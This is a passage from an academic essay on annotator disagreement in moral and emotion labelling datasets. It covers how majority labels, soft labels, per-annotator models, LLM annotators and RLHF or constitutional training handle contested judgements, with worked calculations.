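Disagreement supports a conclusion about definability only if it remains after researchers have removed its other likely causes. They could take comments that careful annotators label differently and show every annotator the whole conversation, the facts behind it and the commenter's explanation. The annotators would all have to answer the same question, such as whether posting the comment was wrong, rather than whether others would object to it. If they also ranked the comments, researchers could see whether they differ only over where to set the threshold for a label. The annotators would also need time to hear each other's reasons, and would have to answer again some weeks later so that researchers could see which answers were stable.

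None of the datasets described so far meets all these conditions. Schouten and colleagues came fairly close when their annotators reviewed one another's answers about Reddit comments, but that review left out every comment whose toxicity the annotators had disagreed about.

If disagreement remained after all this, the annotators might have different definitions, share a vague one or be disagreeing without fault, or the question might just be difficult. Researchers could test whether the definitions differ by asking each annotator to state her criteria and then using them to predict her labels for new comments. If the predictions were accurate for each annotator but the criteria differed, the case would resemble the dispute over torture. The evidence would favour indefinability if no annotator could state criteria that predicted her own labels, and if annotators kept rejecting proposed definitions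 even after agreeing that a comment met the stated conditions. This evidence would not be conclusive, since people can follow a rule they cannot put into words.

To compare moral concepts with mental ones, the same annotators would have to judge emotions under equally good conditions. The commenter's own report would probably settle many disputes about what she felt. Annotators would still disagree about some cases, such as whether the feeling she describes in detail was anger or only annoyance. They would then be disagreeing about how to apply a mental word to facts they all accept, and this is the right disagreement to compare with one about whether a fully understood comment was wrong.

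## What the disagreement does to a model trained on the labels

A developer who trains a classifier on annotators' answers usually needs one label for each text. Most developers use the majority answer, both to train the model and to score it on other texts, so the minority's answers are left out of both steps.

Tied votes require a tie-breaking rule, which can change what the model learns. In several languages of AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech datasets, four annotators judged each text. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Majority Voting* that a text with two votes for "hate" and two for another label counts as hate. Yue and Vance likewise count a two-two split in Civil Comments as toxic. A model trained under either rule learns to flag texts that half the annotators did not label hateful or toxic.

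### Random slips and divided opinion

Workers who labelled posts for *Social Bias Frames* agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time. Two very different situations could produce that figure.

In one, every post has a right answer and annotators slip at random. If each slips with probability e, independently of the others, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.76

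This gives an error rate e of about 0.14 per annotator. The majority label from three annotators is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same post, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 5%.

In the other situation, annotators make no mistakes, but people are evenly divided on 48% of the posts and unanimous on the rest. Two annotators agree on the unanimous 52% and on half of the divided 48%, which again comes to 76%. The majority label on a divided post depends on which annotators happened to see it.

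| | Random slips | Divided opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 76% | 76% |
| Three annotators are unanimous | 64% | 64% |
| Five annotators split three to two | 14% | 30% |
| Two panels of three reach different majorities | 10% | 24% |
| Two panels of nine reach different majorities | 1% | 24% |

When three annotators give yes-or-no answers, the share of posts on which all three agree can be calculated from how often pairs agree, so it cannot show whether they disagree because of slips or because opinion is divided. The two begin to look different with five answers per post. Real datasets probably contain both.

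Adding annotators corrects most random slips. A majority of five would be wrong on about 2% of posts, and a majority of nine on 0.4%. When opinion on a post is evenly divided, the majority label is as random as a coin toss, however large the panel. When opinion divides 60 to 40, a larger panel makes the label more stable. The more popular answer wins a three-person vote 65% of the time and nearly every vote among several hundred people. But 40% of people still reject that label, and a model trained on it gets no information about their disagreement.

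Training also cancels out some accidental labelling errors, because most posts that resemble a mislabelled one carry the right label and the model's predictions tend to follow the majority. Differences of opinion are more likely to concentrate on particular subjects, such as jokes about religion, and the model then learns whichever view was more common among a few annotators.

Some developers give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. MACE, a method from 2013, uses only the annotators' answers to estimate how often each person answers carelessly. This can help with careless mistakes, but someone who consistently rejects the majority's standard may look careless too.

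### The highest score a model could reach

If annotators disagree only because of random slips, a model that always gave the right answer would match a single annotator on 86% of posts and a majority of three on 95%. If they disagree because opinion is divided, no model would match either the single annotator or the majority on more than 76% of posts on average. A developer who sees a score of 76% therefore can't tell whether the model is mediocre or as good as possible.

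Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates this limit for *GoEmotions*. If a share p of people would choose the most popular label for a text, a model that predicts that label will disagree with a randomly chosen person at a rate of 1 − p, and no other prediction does better. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a related limit based on the entropy H of people's answers:

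H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

K is the number of labels, e is now the model's error rate on the text, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probabilities e and 1 − e. Suppose there are seven possible labels, and half of all people would choose anger for a text, a quarter fear and a quarter sadness. The entropy of their choices is 1.5 bits, so the inequality implies e is at least 0.26. The exact limit is 0.5, because even the best prediction, anger, is wrong for half the people. Since Fano's limit is generally looser, Inoshita relies mainly on the exact one.

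Both limits depend on how everyone would answer, but *GoEmotions* has an average of only 3.4 annotators per comment. If people are evenly divided between two labels, the lowest possible error is 50%. Three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and will otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of about 33%. The average estimate is 25%, half the true value. Treating annotators' slips as real differences of opinion makes the estimate too high.

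With the emotions merged into seven groups, a typical classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 38.8% of comments. Inoshita estimated the unavoidable error at 25.8% without a correction for the small number of annotators and 39.1% with a strong correction. A better classifier could therefore reduce the error by about 13 percentage points or not at all, depending on which estimate is right.

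Inoshita chose the most cautious option at each step and claims that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. This limit applies to models that see the same text and predict answers from the same pool of annotators. A model that could read the whole thread might do better.

The same cautious approach gave 41% for a dataset on offensiveness, 36% for one on irony and 42% for the emotions in BRIGHTER. These figures are not evidence that disagreement limits models more for moral labels than for emotions. They are only roughly comparable because the classifiers had no training on those datasets and BRIGHTER lacks the information needed to adjust for slips.

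### Models that agree with people more than people do

Developers sometimes compare a model's score with human agreement, although the two numbers may be on different scales. In *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025), for example, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.55 when identifying moral concerns in text, while the human annotators had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36. Unlike kappa, F1 doesn't correct for chance, so these figures don't show whether the model did better or worse than a person.

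To compare GPT-4 with the annotators on one scale, Bulla and colleagues calculated an F1 for each annotator against the average answers of the others and corrected it for chance, as kappa does. They then put GPT-4 in each annotator's place and repeated the calculation. On Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus, GPT-4 scored 0.48 and the annotators 0.43. The gap was widest for purity (0.31 against 0.16) and loyalty (0.39 against 0.25), and only 0.02 for authority.

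Bulla and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperforms the human annotators. It does score higher on their measure, but that measure favours popular answers. If 70% of people give a text one label and 30% give it the other, a model that always predicts the more popular label agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time. GPT-4 may have scored higher because it gives the popular answer more often than individual annotators do, rather than because it recognises purity better.

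### Where the errors fall

An average score also does not show which texts a model gets wrong. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and all three agreed on 66% of the comments. The researchers trained two small Arabic language models on the majority labels. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, after giving it a written definition and a few examples.

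All three models made more errors on comments that annotators disagreed about. Across the test sets, their predictions differed from the majority label on 30–45% of these comments and on 9–23% of the comments with unanimous labels.

Some of these errors may come from the labels rather than the models. If annotators disagree only because of the random slips described above, the majority label from three annotators is wrong on 14% of the posts they disagree on, and even a perfect model would seem to be wrong on those posts. If opinion is evenly divided, any model would seem to be wrong on half the disputed posts. The observed error rates lie between these two values and also include the models' real mistakes.

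On the three dialects combined, GPT-5.6 Terra had an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.77 for the better of the trained models, but their errors differed. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments that it labeled sexist and the majority did not. The trained models erred about equally in both directions and often missed implicit sexism or comments that prescribed a role for women. A platform that replaced one model with the other would therefore delete different comments.

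### Dropping disputed texts

The simplest remedy is to discard disputed items, as in ETHICS. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tests this on three datasets. Removing the texts with the highest label entropy improved a classifier on the Twitter corpus, helped slightly on the Reddit corpus and did not help on news articles. Removing the same number of texts at random brought no improvement.

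However, the researchers removed the disputed texts before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test also became easier. When opinion is divided as in the example above, a model can match the majority label of three annotators on at most 76% of all posts. If the developer keeps only the posts on which all three agreed, the same model could match about 91% of the labels, but it would still have to classify disputed posts once in use.

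Mokhberian and colleagues also tried removing individual answers instead of whole texts. For each answer, they calculated

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance in meaning from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from texts with the closest other label. A low value means that the text resembles texts with a different label. Removing the answers with the lowest values improved the results on all three datasets.

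This method could also remove a minority's considered judgement. One tweet in the Twitter corpus welcomed the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who had been in their custody. Mokhberian and colleagues say the tweet's labels depend on whether annotators support the police. If most annotators share one view of such tweets, the answers that don't fit the pattern will tend to come from people with the other view.

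### Keeping the disagreement in training

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer. If two of three call a comment sexist, the target is 2/3. When the model assigns a probability q to "sexist", its training loss is

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 2/3. With a majority label, the loss would keep falling as q approached 1.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels hardly changed how well their two trained models matched the majority, but mostly made their predictions less confident on all comments. As a result, the predicted share of votes moved closer to the annotators' actual votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, and further away on unanimous comments in six of eight.

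The trained models also remained poor at telling which comments would divide people. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best of them would have picked the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple method based on word counts and 50% for guessing. Soft labels also don't show why people disagreed.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* that models trained on majority labels often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to texts that annotators had disagreed on. They trained models to give an explanation and a confidence level for each label, and rewarded them for matching the annotators' votes. For one of the models, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the shares of votes fell from 0.20 to 0.16 for offensiveness, and from 0.25 to 0.15 for whether an emotion was positive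 or negative. Accuracy rose slightly. Most of the reduction in the gap came from adding explanations and confidence levels to the training data, before the researchers introduced the rewards.

Developers can also predict each annotator's answers separately, which preserves who disagreed with whom. But some annotators supply too few answers to learn from. Each annotator of *GoEmotions* labelled between 3 and about 4,800 comments, and training a separate model for each of the 82 annotators would take a lot of computation. Belay and colleagues instead put annotators who tended to agree into groups, usually three, and modelled each group.

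The comparison covered 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. A vote among the group models scored higher than a vote among the individual models on 11 datasets. It also scored higher than a model trained on majority labels on 11. On *GoEmotions*, reduced to six emotions, F1 was 0.60 for the group models, 0.47 for the individual models and 0.46 for the majority-label model.

Some of these gains reflect weak baselines. The majority-label model scored 0.24 on sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and 0.27 in Mozambican Portuguese, about what it would have scored by giving every text the most common label. Belay and colleagues scored every approach against majority labels, so the scores don't measure whether a model preserves the minority's view.

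A platform that models annotators separately still has to turn their predicted answers into one decision. Jury learning, a method from 2022, lets the developer choose a panel of annotators and predicts that panel's verdict. This shows whose standards the model applies, but somebody has to justify the choice of panel.

### Settling the disagreement in a guideline

Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that a strict guideline can remove much of the disagreement before training begins. This gives the model a clearer target. But the guideline's writers then decide the contested cases for everyone, and the labels no longer show which of those decisions other readers would reject. If the platform later changes a rule, it also needs new labels for the affected texts.

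### Language models as annotators

Language models can label texts cheaply, but their answers don't vary on the same texts as people's. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,000 *GoEmotions* comments 40 times each, and compared the entropy of each model's answers with the entropy of the human answers to the same comments. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on *GoEmotions*.

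The four models were better at predicting the labels of emotions that have typical words. The correlation between the share of a model's answers that included a label and the share of annotators who chose it was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but at most 0.18 for realisation. The average over all 28 labels was 0.27 to 0.32, only a little higher than the correlations for entropy. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore clear for gratitude and love but weak on average. Human entropy is also hard to measure with three to five annotators, which lowers any correlation with it.

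GPT-5.6 Terra did much the same with a normative label. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked it how many of the three annotators had called each comment sexist. Its answers gave an average F1 of 0.81 against the majority label. But in pairs of one disputed and one unanimous comment, its answers identified the disputed one only 54–62% of the time, depending on the test set.

Repeated answers from one model vary because of random sampling, while answers from different people vary because people differ in experience, values and attention. A developer who replaces annotators with a model may see less disagreement in the data even though people disagree as much as before.

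### Human preferences and written principles

Developers use related methods to train a chatbot's values, such as what it refuses to do and how it responds to moral questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, the people comparing answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

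Reward models commonly convert the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of people prefer A, the reward model's scores for A and B differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This difference preserves the disagreement, but training a chatbot on the scores may remove it, because a chatbot trained only to maximise reward would always give answer A. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of β, the odds in favour of A become exp(0.41/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would give A about 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

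Written principles can replace some of the human comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and the reward model learns about harmlessness from these judgements. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a judge model scores answers using the company's written safety policies.

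In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Claude uses it to generate training examples and rank possible answers. The document generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense instead of defining them. A model applying it must therefore rely on what it learned about these words elsewhere, including from texts whose writers disagree about them.

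A model's labels can differ from the annotators' even when the model is given their definition. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism, which covers comments that demean women or reinforce stereotypes about them. The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled sexist but most of the annotators and both trained models did not. Of these, 35 contained religious or modesty advice, such as one telling a "sister" that wearing the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist.

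The annotators had read longer guidelines with contrasting examples, so GPT-5.6 Terra may have lacked some of the rulings they followed. But people can also disagree about whether telling women how to dress demeans them. The definition doesn't settle that, and neither does the annotators' agreement, since each dialect had only three annotators, all aged between 20 and 31.

In Lu and colleagues' method, contested labels can affect training even though models supply some of the judgements. GPT-4o received the majority label and the annotators' votes for each text, then wrote a reference explanation. The trained model was rewarded partly for matching the annotators' votes and partly for how closely its explanations matched these references, as scored by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers scored 500 cases by hand, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score in 94.5% of them. This is good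 evidence that it could compare two explanations, but not that the reference explanation supported the right label.

Written principles and judge models reduce the number of labels people have to supply, but people still choose the principles. Developers also need human judgments to check whether a judge model applies the principles as intended, and people may disagree about the cases that most need checking.

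### Errors that everyone repeats

Consistent errors can do more harm than random ones, because a model trained on them learns to repeat them. Suppose each annotator mislabels 14% of posts at random, while a judge model mislabels only 5%, all of them comments that quote a slur in order to criticise it. A majority vote of nine annotators reduces the error to 0.4%, but nine runs of the judge model still have an error of 5%, because it gives the same answer every time. A classifier trained on the judge's labels will learn to flag such comments as abusive. If the judge also labels the test set, those mistakes will be scored as correct.

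People can share errors too. In Labat and colleagues' customer-service study, outsiders often marked gratitude where the customers had not, so a model trained on the outsiders' labels would probably learn to detect expressions of thanks. The developer could discover this by asking the customers, but there is no equivalent group to ask when annotators or a judge model consistently misjudge what is morally wrong.
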